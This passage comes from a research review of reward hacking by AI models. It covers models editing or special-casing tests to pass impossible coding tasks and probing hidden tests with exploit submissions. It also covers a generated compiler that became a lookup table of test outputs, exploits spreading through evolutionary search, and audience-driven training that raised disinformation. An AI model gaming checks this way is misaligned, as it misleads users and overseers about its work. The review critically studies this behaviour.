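GPT-4o used the checklist exploit in 0.2 per cent of single attempts, so ten independent attempts would find it at least once about 2 per cent of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁰). The table gives the same calculation for the three models with a published single-attempt rate. These rates are based on very few events, about two for GPT-4o and three for o1-mini, so the last column uses the highest single-attempt rate still reasonably consistent with the data (a one-sided 95 per cent limit).

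| Model | Single attempts | Share using the exploit | Expected in ten independent attempts | Expected at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10,240 | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1,024 | 0.2% | 2% | 6% |
| o1-mini | 256 | 1.1% | 10% | 26% |

Luck over many tries clearly doesn't explain how often models used the exploit with feedback. GPT-4o-mini reached 2 per cent, about seven times the highest rate it could plausibly reach in ten blind attempts. Even fifty blind attempts would bring it to only 1.5 per cent. The highest measured curve reached 97 per cent. To get there in ten independent attempts, a model would have to use the exploit in about 30 per cent of single attempts, but none of the measured single-attempt rates is above 1.1 per cent.

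The comparison doesn't show which part of the loop made the difference. The model in the loop saw its reward, its earlier answers and a request to reflect on how to improve, while independent attempts included none of these. Even without a reward, the request implies that the last answer was wrong. The experiment didn't include runs with the same request and either no reward or a random one, which would have separated these influences.

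### What the design built in

The truthful answer scored −1 every time, so a model had no honest way to improve and explored only dishonest ones. Most real loops reward honest progress at least a little, and a model might then keep working on the task and never look for an exploit. McKee-Reid and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but reply that Denison and colleagues got similar results with a reward that also favoured helpful and honest answers. Those results came from training, though, so they don't show how often a model would turn to the exploit within a single context.

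The curve also couldn't fall, because it counted the runs in which the model had used the exploit by a given attempt. A model with a small, constant chance of using the exploit on each attempt would produce a rising curve too, so the evidence comes from comparing the curve's height with that of blind repetition. Each run stopped once the model used the exploit, so we don't know whether a model that had lied once would have lied again or gone back to the truthful answer.

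The prompts also encouraged the model to seek a higher score. They told the model that it was in training, gave the range of possible rewards, and said it had a space for reasoning that neither the user nor the training process could see. The user added that missing something on the checklist would be very upsetting. Other parts of the prompts discouraged cheating, since they said that helpful and harmless answers would get the highest scores, and the user warned of a later check for lying. The model was therefore led to expect a reward for good behaviour but received a low one. Some models may have concluded that the instructions were mistaken about what the user wanted.

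I would put little weight on the 97 per cent as an estimate of how often models cheat in ordinary use.

This result comes from a single task in which lying was the only way to succeed. Given these objections, it supports a narrower claim, that a model that almost never uses an exploit in single attempts can still find and use it after seeing its honest attempts score badly. A safety test that gives each model one attempt per task would have missed this behaviour completely in GPT-4o-mini.

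### Games that an honest player can win

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) avoids some of these problems, because its games can reward honest play and a run continues after the exploit. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each played 20 runs of ten Wordle games and kept their memory of earlier games. The answer was in a file that they could find and open. The models often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they first used the file. After that, they almost always used it again.

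The late start is weak evidence that the models learned from their rewards. A model with a constant 20 per cent chance of finding the file in each game would, on average, first find it in the fifth game. The repetition is more informative, since a constant chance would not produce it. Some of it may come from differences between models and runs, and some from models remembering where the answer is and no longer having to search. There is little sign that models drop an exploit once they have used it. The checklist experiment couldn't test whether they do. Two other models, Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5, never used the file in this setting.

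The same study varied how strongly the prompt pushed the model to win, using single games of Wordle and two other puzzles. Some prompts asked the model to win, others promised reward and punishment, and the most extreme threatened to replace the model if it lost. The added pressure made little difference to how often models used exploits, and Claude and Gemini used them less under greater pressure. Pressure in the wording may therefore explain less of the checklist result than it first appears to, although these models were newer and were not asked to reflect on a low reward. Harder puzzles led to more exploits for most models, which fits the idea that models turn to exploits when honest play is failing.

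### Coding tasks with no honest solution

Experiments with impossible coding tasks come closer to measuring whether more feedback causes more cheating. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written specification. One version has a test that requires a wrong answer, and another has two tests that require incompatible answers. The instructions gave the specification priority over the tests, so a model could pass only by cheating, typically by changing the tests or adding a special exception for the tested case.

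The main experiments allowed up to ten submissions, with feedback on the failed tests after each. To measure the effect of this feedback, Zhong and colleagues compared these results with those from a single submission. Averaged over the models, allowing several submissions raised cheating from 33 to 38 per cent on SWE-bench tasks (repairs to real software projects) with incompatible tests, and raised success on the unaltered tasks from 80 to 83 per cent.

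The five-point increase is small next to the checklist result. If each submission had an independent 33 per cent chance of cheating, ten submissions would have raised the rate to 98 per cent. It rose only to 38 per cent, so most runs that would not have cheated with one submission did not cheat with more. Cheating seems to depend mostly on the model and the task, and much less on the number of submissions allowed. But the comparison may understate the effect of repeated attempts. The agents could run commands and, in the main setup, read the tests, so even an agent with one submission could try its program several times before handing it in. The comparison also covers only two submission limits, so it can't show whether the extra cheating came after the second submission or the tenth.

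In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) looked more closely at when agents cheat. The study used the simpler of the two benchmarks, in which the agent writes a single function. Agents could submit up to three times and run the visible tests between submissions. On tasks with one wrong expected answer, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in 39 of 90 runs, Claude Opus 5.5 in 5 of 90 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in 2 of 60. No model passed a task with incompatible tests.

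Ghosh compared 55 cheating runs, some of them from a condition with a warning about monitoring, with 305 others. The cheating runs did not contain longer streaks of failed tests, which counts against the idea that repeated failure pushes models into cheating. Given one run of each kind, picking the one with the longer streak would identify the cheating run about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. In 16 of the 55 cheating runs, the model wrote the cheat into its first program, before it had run any test. The figure for a separate set of Sonnet runs was 63 per cent, but it was uncertain enough that chance remains a reasonable explanation, and the link disappeared when the comparison accounted for how far each run had got.

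This analysis was exploratory, and nobody deliberately varied the feedback. A single failure may still matter, since the other 39 cheats came after at least one failed test run. But the analysis is evidence against the idea that the model tries honestly for a long time and then gives in. On these tasks, the model can open the test file, see the wrong answer that the test expects, and write a program to match. It already knows what the evaluator rewards, so it learns little from a low reward. In the checklist experiment, the model had to try things to find out what earned reward. That difference could explain why feedback mattered so much in that experiment and so little on these tasks, though no study has varied both the visibility of the evaluator and the number of rounds.

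Models also seem to cheat more when they have no honest alternative. Zhong and colleagues gave models the option of stopping and asking for human help when they found an error in the task. On the SWE-bench tasks with incompatible tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 per cent, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49 to 12 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. The models were also told to use the new option, so the instruction may explain some of the drop. Changing only the wording had a large effect on the single-function tasks with incompatible tests, where GPT-5 cheated more than 85 per cent of the time under loose instructions and 1 per cent under strict ones that told it to stop and explain the flaw.

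*CheatBench* (2026), a broader test of cheating by AI agents, warns that an obviously impossible task can leave an agent unsure what the user expects. A model that satisfies an incorrect test may have decided that the test reflects the user's latest wishes. This explanation is weaker for Zhong and colleagues' tasks, where the instructions settled the conflict in advance. But small changes in wording had a large effect, which suggests that some of the cheating came from confusion about which instruction to follow.

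### Submissions used to study the scorer

When the tests are hidden, a model can't read them to find an answer that passes. Zhong and colleagues found that hiding them brought successful cheating close to zero with 2025 models. But METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI models, reported in June that a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

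The model in the checklist experiment made an honest attempt and learned something from its failure. GPT-5.6 Sol went further and made some submissions in order to learn about the scorer. Each extra round then becomes a chance to gather information, so more rounds could plausibly make this kind of exploit more effective. METR did not vary the number of rounds, so its results don't test this.

METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and noted that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. The cheating was common enough to make the main measurement unreliable. That measurement estimates how many hours of human work a task can require before the model's success rate falls to 50%. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither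 figure a robust measure of what the model can do.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes agents that reason explicitly about fooling the grader, sometimes while citing the instruction not to. It also reports Thaman's finding that 72 per cent of reward-hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, often one that presented the exploit as legitimate problem-solving. A stated rationale makes an exploit easier to recognise, but it doesn't show whether the model got the idea from its earlier failures or would have had it on the first attempt.

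## Programs rewritten against tests and benchmarks

A coding loop can run for a hundred rounds or more, so it matters a great deal which version the model edits next. Software outside the model makes that choice. It picks an existing version of the program, the model edits it, and the new version runs against the visible tests, which the model can use to check its work. The software records the share of tests that passed and picks again. If one edit in a hundred happens to pass the tests without working correctly, the software may keep that version and give it to the model for further edits.

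Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, compared three search methods:

- Linear follows a single chain. The model always edits the latest version, and the loop returns the last one even if an earlier one scored higher.
- Autoresearch also follows a single chain, but it keeps track of the version with the highest visible score and returns that one.
- AIDE searches a tree. It goes back to the most promising version so far and has the model repair it, improve it or write a new draft, so one version can have several descendants. The model sees the versions that led to the one it is editing, but none of the other branches.

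In a single chain, an exploit survives only if later edits leave it in place. Autoresearch and AIDE keep it until another program scores higher on the visible tests. All four authors have a stake in this comparison because AIDE is their own method and they work at Weco AI, which sells tools for this kind of search.

### Faster kernels without faster training

The same four researchers had already studied smaller programs in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on a graphics processor. The models also worked on 10 algorithm problems, such as scheduling and packing. Each run was a tree search of 100 steps.

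For a kernel, the proxy score was its speed when run alone, and the true measure was how fast a whole model trained with the new kernel installed. For an algorithm, the proxy was its score on a limited set of test cases, and the true measure was its score on the full hidden set. Zhao and colleagues counted a kernel run as reward hacking if the new kernel was faster than the original when run alone, but training with it was no faster or failed.

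By this count, 73.8 per cent of the kernel runs and 46.8 per cent of the algorithm runs improved their proxy score without any real improvement. These totals cover five set-ups, and in four of them the model also reviewed its own run for exploits. The table gives the rates without that review.

| Model | Kernel runs with only a proxy gain | Algorithm runs with only a proxy gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% ± 0.8 | 43.3% ± 19.3 |
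| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70.5% ± 4.1 | 55.7% ± 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84.0% ± 3.1 | 33.3% ± 13.1 |

The margins of error are too wide to rank the models on the algorithm problems, because there were only ten. On kernels, the model with the lowest rate had the largest average difference between its proxy gain and its real gain, so a low rate doesn't mean the errors were small.

Some of these runs contain real exploits. A model can make a kernel faster by switching off the calculation of gradients, which training needs, or by making the kernel work only for a narrow range of inputs. Other runs may be legitimate speedups that made no measurable difference to training time. If an operation takes 2 per cent of training time, doubling its speed makes training about 1 per cent faster, and a slightly noisy measurement could show no gain. The counting rule has no margin for noise, so that run would count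 as hacking. The model would have done nothing wrong, although the proxy score would still mislead a user who cares about training time.

The figure for kernels rose from 26.4 per cent at step 10 to 57.8 per cent at step 100. In the abstract the researchers call it the percentage of reward hacking, but in the results they call it the share of tasks that succeeded on the proxy minus the share that succeeded on the real measure. The two quantities are equal only if every kernel that speeds up training also runs faster alone. A kernel that sped up training but did not run faster alone would reduce the difference between the success rates without changing the hacking rate. Every run lasted 100 steps, yet neither description explains why the figure at step 100 is well below the 73.8 per cent for kernel runs overall.

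Even if the figure is a hacking rate, the rise doesn't show that later gains were less genuine than early ones. A run can't count as hacking until it has a proxy gain, and many runs may not have one by step 10. Suppose a quarter of proxy gains carry over to training at every step. If 35 per cent of runs have a proxy gain at step 10 and 77 per cent have one at step 100, the hacking rate rises from 26 to 58 per cent, even though the share of gains that carry over hasn't changed. To rule this out, the researchers would need to report that share at each step.

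### Whole systems built from a specification

*SpecBench*, published in May 2026, has 30 much larger tasks, from a program that reads a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). The agent gets a written specification, starter code with the functions left empty, and a set of visible tests. Each visible test checks one feature, and the held-out tests check features in combination. For a database, the visible tests check separately that it can join two tables, group rows and filter groups, while a held-out test may require all three in one query. For each task, Zhao and colleagues wrote or obtained a reference program that passes both sets of tests, so a perfect score is possible. Their proxy gap is the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate.

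They ran about 2,000 searches with three coding agents: Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. Strong and weak models alike had close to perfect visible scores, so only the held-out scores clearly separated them. Models with greater general ability had smaller gaps between visible and held-out scores, but even the strongest had some gap.

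Larger programs had larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program (the abstract gives 28). The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs above 25,000. A 100-point gap means that a program passed every visible test and failed every held-out one. The fit is loose, with an R-squared of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation.

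The apparent effect of program size may also be due to thin testing. The short tasks have 53 visible tests on average and the long ones 54, although the long programs are about nine times as large. The short tasks therefore have one visible test for about every 100 lines, and the long ones have one for every 840. Zhao and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that the number of connections between parts of a program grows much faster than the number of tests. If that is right, a long task with proportionally more tests might have a much smaller gap.

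No search method was reliably safer than the others. Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three. Codex got its best held-out scores with AIDE and its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest gap with AIDE. The model mattered more than the search method. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports a similar result for performance on machine-learning tasks, where agents had 24 hours to refine their solutions. One search rule always extended the best version, another balanced good versions against less explored ones, and a third started afresh each time. The largest difference between any two was 2.7 percentile points, and its confidence interval included zero.

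More search did not close the gap in *SpecBench*. The typical gap stayed above zero at every step, and for Codex and Claude Code it started small and rose in the later steps. The 90th-percentile gap stayed high and often grew. The typical gap rose under AIDE and Linear and was flatter under Autoresearch. Linear never selects a version by its score, so selection can't be the only cause. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model may be adding a special fix for each failing test without improving the design that all features share.

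The gap can also grow when both scores rise but the visible one rises faster. The starter code passes almost nothing, so the gap must start close to zero. The curves over time show only the gap, so they can't show whether the other score rose more slowly or fell.

### The compiler that memorised its tests

One *SpecBench* run showed a clear decline. Codex, searching with AIDE, had to write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions a machine can run. It wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones, a gap of 10 points.

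Later in the same run, Codex instead put the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler already installed on the machine, and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. When the resulting compiler receives a program, it looks for that exact source text in the table and produces code that prints the stored answer. It can't translate any other program. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests.

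AIDE selected the lookup table because its visible score was higher, at 97 against 53. The user would have received a program that compiles nothing new, although the search had already produced one that handled more than four in ten of the held-out tests. Autoresearch would have made the same choice between the two, since it also returns the version with the highest visible score. Linear would have returned the last version, whatever its score. The selection rule therefore made the model's exploit the final result, and a user who saw only the visible scores would have mistaken the change for a 44-point gain.

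### How much of the gap is hacking

Zhao and colleagues sorted the generated programs by type of failure and found that deliberate exploits like the lookup table were rare. Missed edge cases and features that failed in combination were far more common. One database passed every visible test but only about 35 per cent of the held-out ones. It had separate code for each kind of operation, and the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had added. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate hacking.

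An honest programmer of limited skill would also show a gap on these tests. Suppose a program handles any one feature correctly 95 per cent of the time and the failures are independent. It passes 95 per cent of the tests that need one feature but only 81 per cent of those that need four (0.95⁴). This gap of about 14 points would be the same if the programmer had never seen a test. Limited skill also fits the finding that weaker models have larger gaps. Adding combined-feature tests to the visible set had mixed results, which suggests that on some tasks the agents couldn't do the work even when the visible tests covered it.

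The researchers' own comparison case raises the same doubt. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler of 186,000 lines under human supervision, in a project that was separate from *SpecBench* and used a different test suite. The compiler passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points, although nobody had optimised it against the visible tests. Almost all of its failures came from compiling invalid programs that it should have rejected. Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that reward hacking also occurs in supervised work, because the suite that guided the project contained only valid programs. It could equally be an ordinary omission. The comparison is also not fully independent, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from the project's own suite.

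A small gap can also be misleading. On the compiler task, some agents had a gap of zero because their programs didn't work at all.

The gap does measure how far the visible score overstates the quality of the finished program, which matters to a user whatever the cause. One way to find out how much of the gap the loop produced would be to have the same agent write the program from the specification alone, with no visible tests, then score the result on both sets of tests. *SpecBench* has no such comparison, so its best evidence of hacking is in individual runs like the compiler case, where a higher visible score came with a lower held-out score. The average gaps are better read as an upper limit on hacking.

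### Searches that overfit less than expected

Results from machine-learning competitions suggest that a long search need not do much damage. An agent writes programs that learn to make predictions from data. A validation score, the program's accuracy on reserved data, guides the search, and separate test data decide the final ranking. Repeated use of the same validation data could in principle favour programs that happen to suit those examples. Earlier research had found that choosing the final program by its test score instead of its validation score would raise the share of cases that win medals by 9 to 13 percentage points, so selection by validation score was clearly choosing some of the wrong programs.

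Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, attribute most of this to noisy evaluation. In earlier systems, agents reported their own scores, bugs sometimes inflated them, and different programs could face different random splits of the data, so a mediocre program could win by getting an easy split. *AIRA2* gave every program the same split, hid the answers from the agent and kept separate data for the final choice. The agent's average percentile on the competition leaderboards then rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the "overfitting" in earlier work came from noise, not from memorising the data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) likewise treats overfitting as normally small in machine-learning research and examines what keeps it small.

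This doesn't contradict *SpecBench*, because the proxies differ. In the competitions, the validation data are a random sample of the same kind of data as the test, so a program that does well on one should usually do well on the other. The visible tests in *SpecBench* differ in kind from the held-out ones, and a kernel's speed in isolation differs from the speed of training. A longer search can exploit these differences even if every measurement is exact.

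### How one exploit becomes the parent of many

Evolutionary search uses selection more heavily than AIDE does. It keeps an archive of programs, picks one or two as parents, favoring high scores, and has a model write an edited version. In OpenEvolve, an open-source engine for this kind of search, the model also reads several other programs from the archive, chosen for high scores or for variety. The new program enters the archive if it scores well enough, and can then become a parent. An exploit can pass from parent to child, or the model can copy it from one of the other programs it reads.

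The selection rule in *AIRA2* shows how quickly this can build up. The programs are ranked by score, with rank 1 the best, and the probability of drawing program *i* from an archive of *N* is

*p*(*i*) = (*N* − *r*ᵢ + 1)^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ (*N* − *r*ⱼ + 1)^(1/*T*),

where *r*ᵢ is the program's rank and a lower *T* favours the top more strongly. With ten programs and *T* = 1, a single exploit in first place is the parent 10/55 of the time, or 18 per cent. If its descendants keep the exploit and fill the top five places, one of them is the parent 40/55 of the time, or 73 per cent. Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, warn that a single inflated score can make the rest of a search meaningless in this way, and their own system bars any program that a separate checker flags from becoming a parent.

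*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), a study from IBM Research, examined 600 evolutionary runs over five tasks. One task was to schedule 300 database transactions so that they finish quickly. The highest-scoring program scheduled only 3 of them, and the evaluator accepted it with a score about five times the baseline. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score. Some may have found it independently, but so many identical exploits in one run more likely came from a shared ancestor.

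The exploit also changed the study's main comparison, between evolutionary search and independent sampling. In independent sampling, the model writes each program from the task description without seeing earlier ones. AdaEvolve, the method with the exploit, appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06. When Oved and colleagues counted only programs that scheduled every transaction, the factor fell to 1.02. They had to drop three runs because the exploit had completely taken over the top of the archive. Those were only 3 of the 120 runs on this task, but people normally report the best result of many runs, so one successful exploit can determine the reported result.

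Running a program again does not always reveal the exploit. In another task, the program had to plan the cheapest way to send data across a network, and the evaluator calculated the cost from network details that the program itself supplied. With false details, a plan could deliver all the data and still be scored at a fraction of its true cost, and rerunning the program would produce the same false cost. Oved and colleagues caught this only by comparing the submitted network with the real one.

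Evolution brought real gains on one of the five tasks, a geometry problem whose evaluator checked the solutions properly. It beat independent sampling there by 23 to 28 per cent for the same amount of computation. On the other four tasks, its advantage was 5 per cent or less.

### A missing length check

An exploit can start as a very small edit. In *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026) used OpenEvolve to search for ways to reduce a language model's memory use. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word) in the KV cache. The evolved program had to choose which tokens to keep, and it was scored on how well the model then answered questions about a long text.

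In two of four runs, the final program was supposed to discard 88 per cent of the tokens, yet it scored 95.6, almost the same as the 95.7 the model scored with nothing discarded. This made Poudel and colleagues suspicious, and they found that both programs were keeping every token. The original code put the *k* most important tokens last and returned only those. An edit had dropped the last part of the line, so the function returned all the tokens, and the evaluator did not check how many were returned. With the line repaired, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0, while the best policy in the whole project scored 84.6.

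Leaving out a few characters is an ordinary programming slip, and nothing here suggests that the model was trying to cheat. The search discards most slips because they lower a program's score, but it kept this one, which raised the score almost to the maximum.

In a longer run of 1,500 iterations, the same exploit replaced a good program. At iteration 1,073 the best program was a genuine policy that scored 90.7, about half a point below the project's best result at that level of compression. At iteration 1,264 a program that again kept every token scored 95.6 and took first place. The model had edited a function that comments in the code marked as off limits, but OpenEvolve did not enforce the limit and the prompt did not mention it. The exploit came from a different line of programs than the genuine policy. A genuine policy was unlikely to regain first place, because discarding tokens usually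 reduces accuracy. Poudel and colleagues had to go back through the run's history to recover the earlier program. Only one of three planned runs of this length finished, so we can't tell from it how often such a replacement happens.

Search can also change the agent that writes the programs. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes searches over an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and code around its model) to make it write secure software. One evolved harness got a perfect score on the 30 tasks that guided the search, where the original scored 46.7, but the researchers read the code it produced and found that the code wasn't secure. In other runs, they repeatedly found evolved harnesses that contained details of the search tasks' crashes. An exploit of this kind outlasts the search because the harness shapes every program the agent later writes.

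### Reports from AlphaEvolve's users

Users of AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary coding system, describe the same problem in ordinary research. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. They call reward hacking a frequent failure but don't give a rate. One user said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but it still found exploits. Another user reported that it "created a new class type list in which it updated the meaning of length." An evaluator that checks the length of such a list gets whatever number the program has set.

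The mathematicians mostly dealt with this by running short experiments, checking the output and rewriting the evaluator before starting a run of several days. They found new results, and some have published them. Unlike the automatic loops in *SpecBench*, though, their process had a person reading the output between searches.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev et al., 2025) gives an example of how a sensible-looking evaluator can accept wrong answers. A problem may require a function to be positive everywhere. A program can't check infinitely many points, so the evaluator tests a finite set. AlphaEvolve can then score well with a function that is positive at those points but negative somewhere between them.

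A search at Google DeepMind for better misuse detectors had a more encouraging result. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. The search tried about 2,500 designs and cut the starting probe's test error by about half. The final design also did better on the measure the team later adopted, with a test error of 2.53 per cent against 3.53 per cent for the original type of probe.

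The test results still improved less than the validation scores did. Kramár and colleagues think a large early gain came partly from "climbing randomness". The same design scores differently depending on the random numbers that training starts from, and the search had kept some designs that scored well by luck. They reduced the problem by training each design several times, and they recommend tracking measures that the search doesn't optimize.

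In a related search, the team used AlphaEvolve to write better jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) to test the probes. Some early jailbreaks were so long that they crashed the server, and the evaluator counted the missing reply as a success. The team changed the evaluator to count a missing reply as a failure, which reduced the problem.

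## Audience reactions and other outside feedback as the score

A model that runs a social media account can use its readers' reactions as its score. It publishes a post, software counts the likes and replies, and the model writes the next post with the earlier posts and their counts in its context. Unlike the intermediate drafts in the essay and coding loops, which nobody outside the loop had to read, every post reaches an audience, so going back to an earlier version doesn't undo a later version's effect on readers.

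The score may also be accurate and still omit harm. A model judge can overrate an essay, but a count of 900 likes is correct if 900 people liked the post. The count doesn't show how many readers the post misled or how many people it insulted, some of whom never saw it. Sales, votes and customer ratings have the same limitation, and measuring them more carefully wouldn't remove it.

Harm can increase even if a model doesn't aim for it. Suppose a model writes ten drafts and publishes the most engaging one, and engagement and toxicity have a correlation of 0.3 across drafts. If both are normally distributed, the published draft is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for engagement, and so about 0.46 above the mean for toxicity (0.3 × 1.54). With no correlation, toxicity wouldn't rise on average, so the danger depends on what a particular audience likes.

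Alexander Pan, Jones, Jagadeesan and Steinhardt, who named in-context reward hacking in 2024, found that tweets became more toxic as a model repeatedly revised them to be more engaging. This account comes second-hand from a short summary by Jane Pan and colleagues, which gives no figures for engagement or toxicity. According to the summary, the humans in the experiment were simulated, so the engagement score estimated how people would react.

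### Training on a simulated audience's choices

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) measured what happens when a model learns from an audience's choices. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches for US congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou prompted them to write persuasive or popular messages while staying faithful to the product description, biography or article. The models wrote two versions of each message. GPT-4o-mini then played twenty readers with different biographies, who commented on the two versions and chose one.

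El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most readers preferred. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The simulated readers then compared messages from the trained and untrained models on new items, and GPT-4o checked the messages for several kinds of harm.

The abstract reports a 6.3 per cent increase in sales with 14.0 per cent more deceptive marketing, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and a 7.5 per cent increase in engagement with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The gains and the harms are measured on different scales. The 6.3 per cent increase in sales means that readers preferred the trained model's pitch in 56.3 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would be a tie. The harm figures are relative increases, mostly from low starting rates.

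Two of the pairs also combine results from different models or methods. The sales gain of 6.3 came from Llama without text feedback, where deceptive marketing rose by 5.7 per cent, not 14.0. The election gain came from Llama, but the 22.3 per cent figure came from Qwen. The table includes only results with text feedback, so each row describes one trained model.

| Task | Model | Comparisons won after training | Harm checked | Messages flagged, before → after | Relative change |
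|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% → 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% → 5.53% | −28.9% |

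Llama's 14.0 per cent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about 3 more flagged pitches in 1,024. That could easily be noise, since three runs of the check on the untrained model gave rates from 1.76 to 2.54 per cent. The rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 flagged posts to 49, is much too large to be noise. But Llama's posts on the same task contained less disinformation after training, even though readers liked them more.

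The check detected any number or quantitative claim that did not appear in the source text, and "disinformation" is a strong word for that. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, which is clearly disinformation, but a correct statistic that the model remembered from elsewhere would also have counted.

Most of the gain in popularity can't have come from the flagged messages. A message that wins every comparison is only 50 points better than a tie, so if 2.60 per cent of Llama's pitches were flagged, they could have contributed at most 1.3 of its 5.9 points. For Qwen's social media posts, the limit is 2.4 of 7.5 points. Unless the checks missed a lot of deception, a seller or publisher could have kept most of the benefit without using the flagged messages.

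It is also unclear how much of the harm came from the audience. Qwen's misrepresentation rose although its pitches barely became more popular, so some of the change may be a side effect of training. Training a model on randomly chosen versions would have tested this, but El and Zou did not do this. They repeated the experiment with readers described by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, and the trained models again won more comparisons. On average, misrepresentation and populist language rose, election disinformation didn't change, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

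El and Zou tested one of these results on people. Thirty-eight survey participants compared product descriptions written by Llama before and after training with text feedback. They preferred the trained model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 per cent), close to the 55.9 per cent in simulation. This supports using simulated readers to predict which sales pitches people like. It doesn't show that people prefer deceptive ones, because at a rate of 2.6 per cent, only one or two of the 49 descriptions would have been flagged as deceptive.

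These models learned through changes to their weights, so the experiment doesn't measure drift within a context. It does support the claim that the text an audience prefers sometimes contains invented facts or inflammatory language, which gives a model an incentive to produce them. A model that is shown its past posts and their popularity would have the same incentive, but the experiment doesn't show how strongly it would respond.

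### Loopholes in simulated rules

Feedback from outside can also come through rules, such as a fare system that makes some routes cheaper than others. For *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated settings in which a model earns points for outcomes under a set of rules. Thirty-two of them use real regulations as they were before someone closed a loophole. The prompts asked for a high score and didn't mention loopholes.

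In the airline setting, a traveller earns points for reaching a destination cheaply. In one plan, the traveller would buy a ticket to a more distant city with a connection at the real destination, then leave the airport there and skip the last flight. The traveller would bring only hand luggage, since a checked bag would continue to the final stop. The plan got a cheap fare by defeating the purpose of the airline's pricing rules.

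The social media setting shows how a score can leave out harm to readers. A post earned 1 point per 1,000 views, but the account lost 10 points if the platform removed content and 100 if the platform suspended the account. A misleading post that the moderators missed would therefore lose no points.

A simulator run by Gemini 3 Flash turned each plan into actions and calculated its points. When a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a rule against it and added the rule to the next prompt. Most of the paper concerns a model that Liu and colleagues trained on these scores, but they also tried three methods that left the weights unchanged. Each method could produce the same number of plans per setting:

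- One-shot sampling wrote all its plans independently, without feedback.
- Iterative prompting showed the model the growing list of new rules before each attempt.
- Evolutionary search started from one-shot plans and had the model combine and alter the high-scoring ones.

The table shows the percentage of known loopholes that each method found. The synthetic settings contain planted loopholes, and the fictional settings contain the same loopholes in invented worlds.

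| Method | Historical | Synthetic | Fictional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot sampling | 53.8 | 44.2 | 60.6 |
| Iterative prompting | 42.8 | 46.5 | 50.9 |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4 | 52.4 | 59.5 |
| Training | 61.3 | 52.0 | 52.1 |

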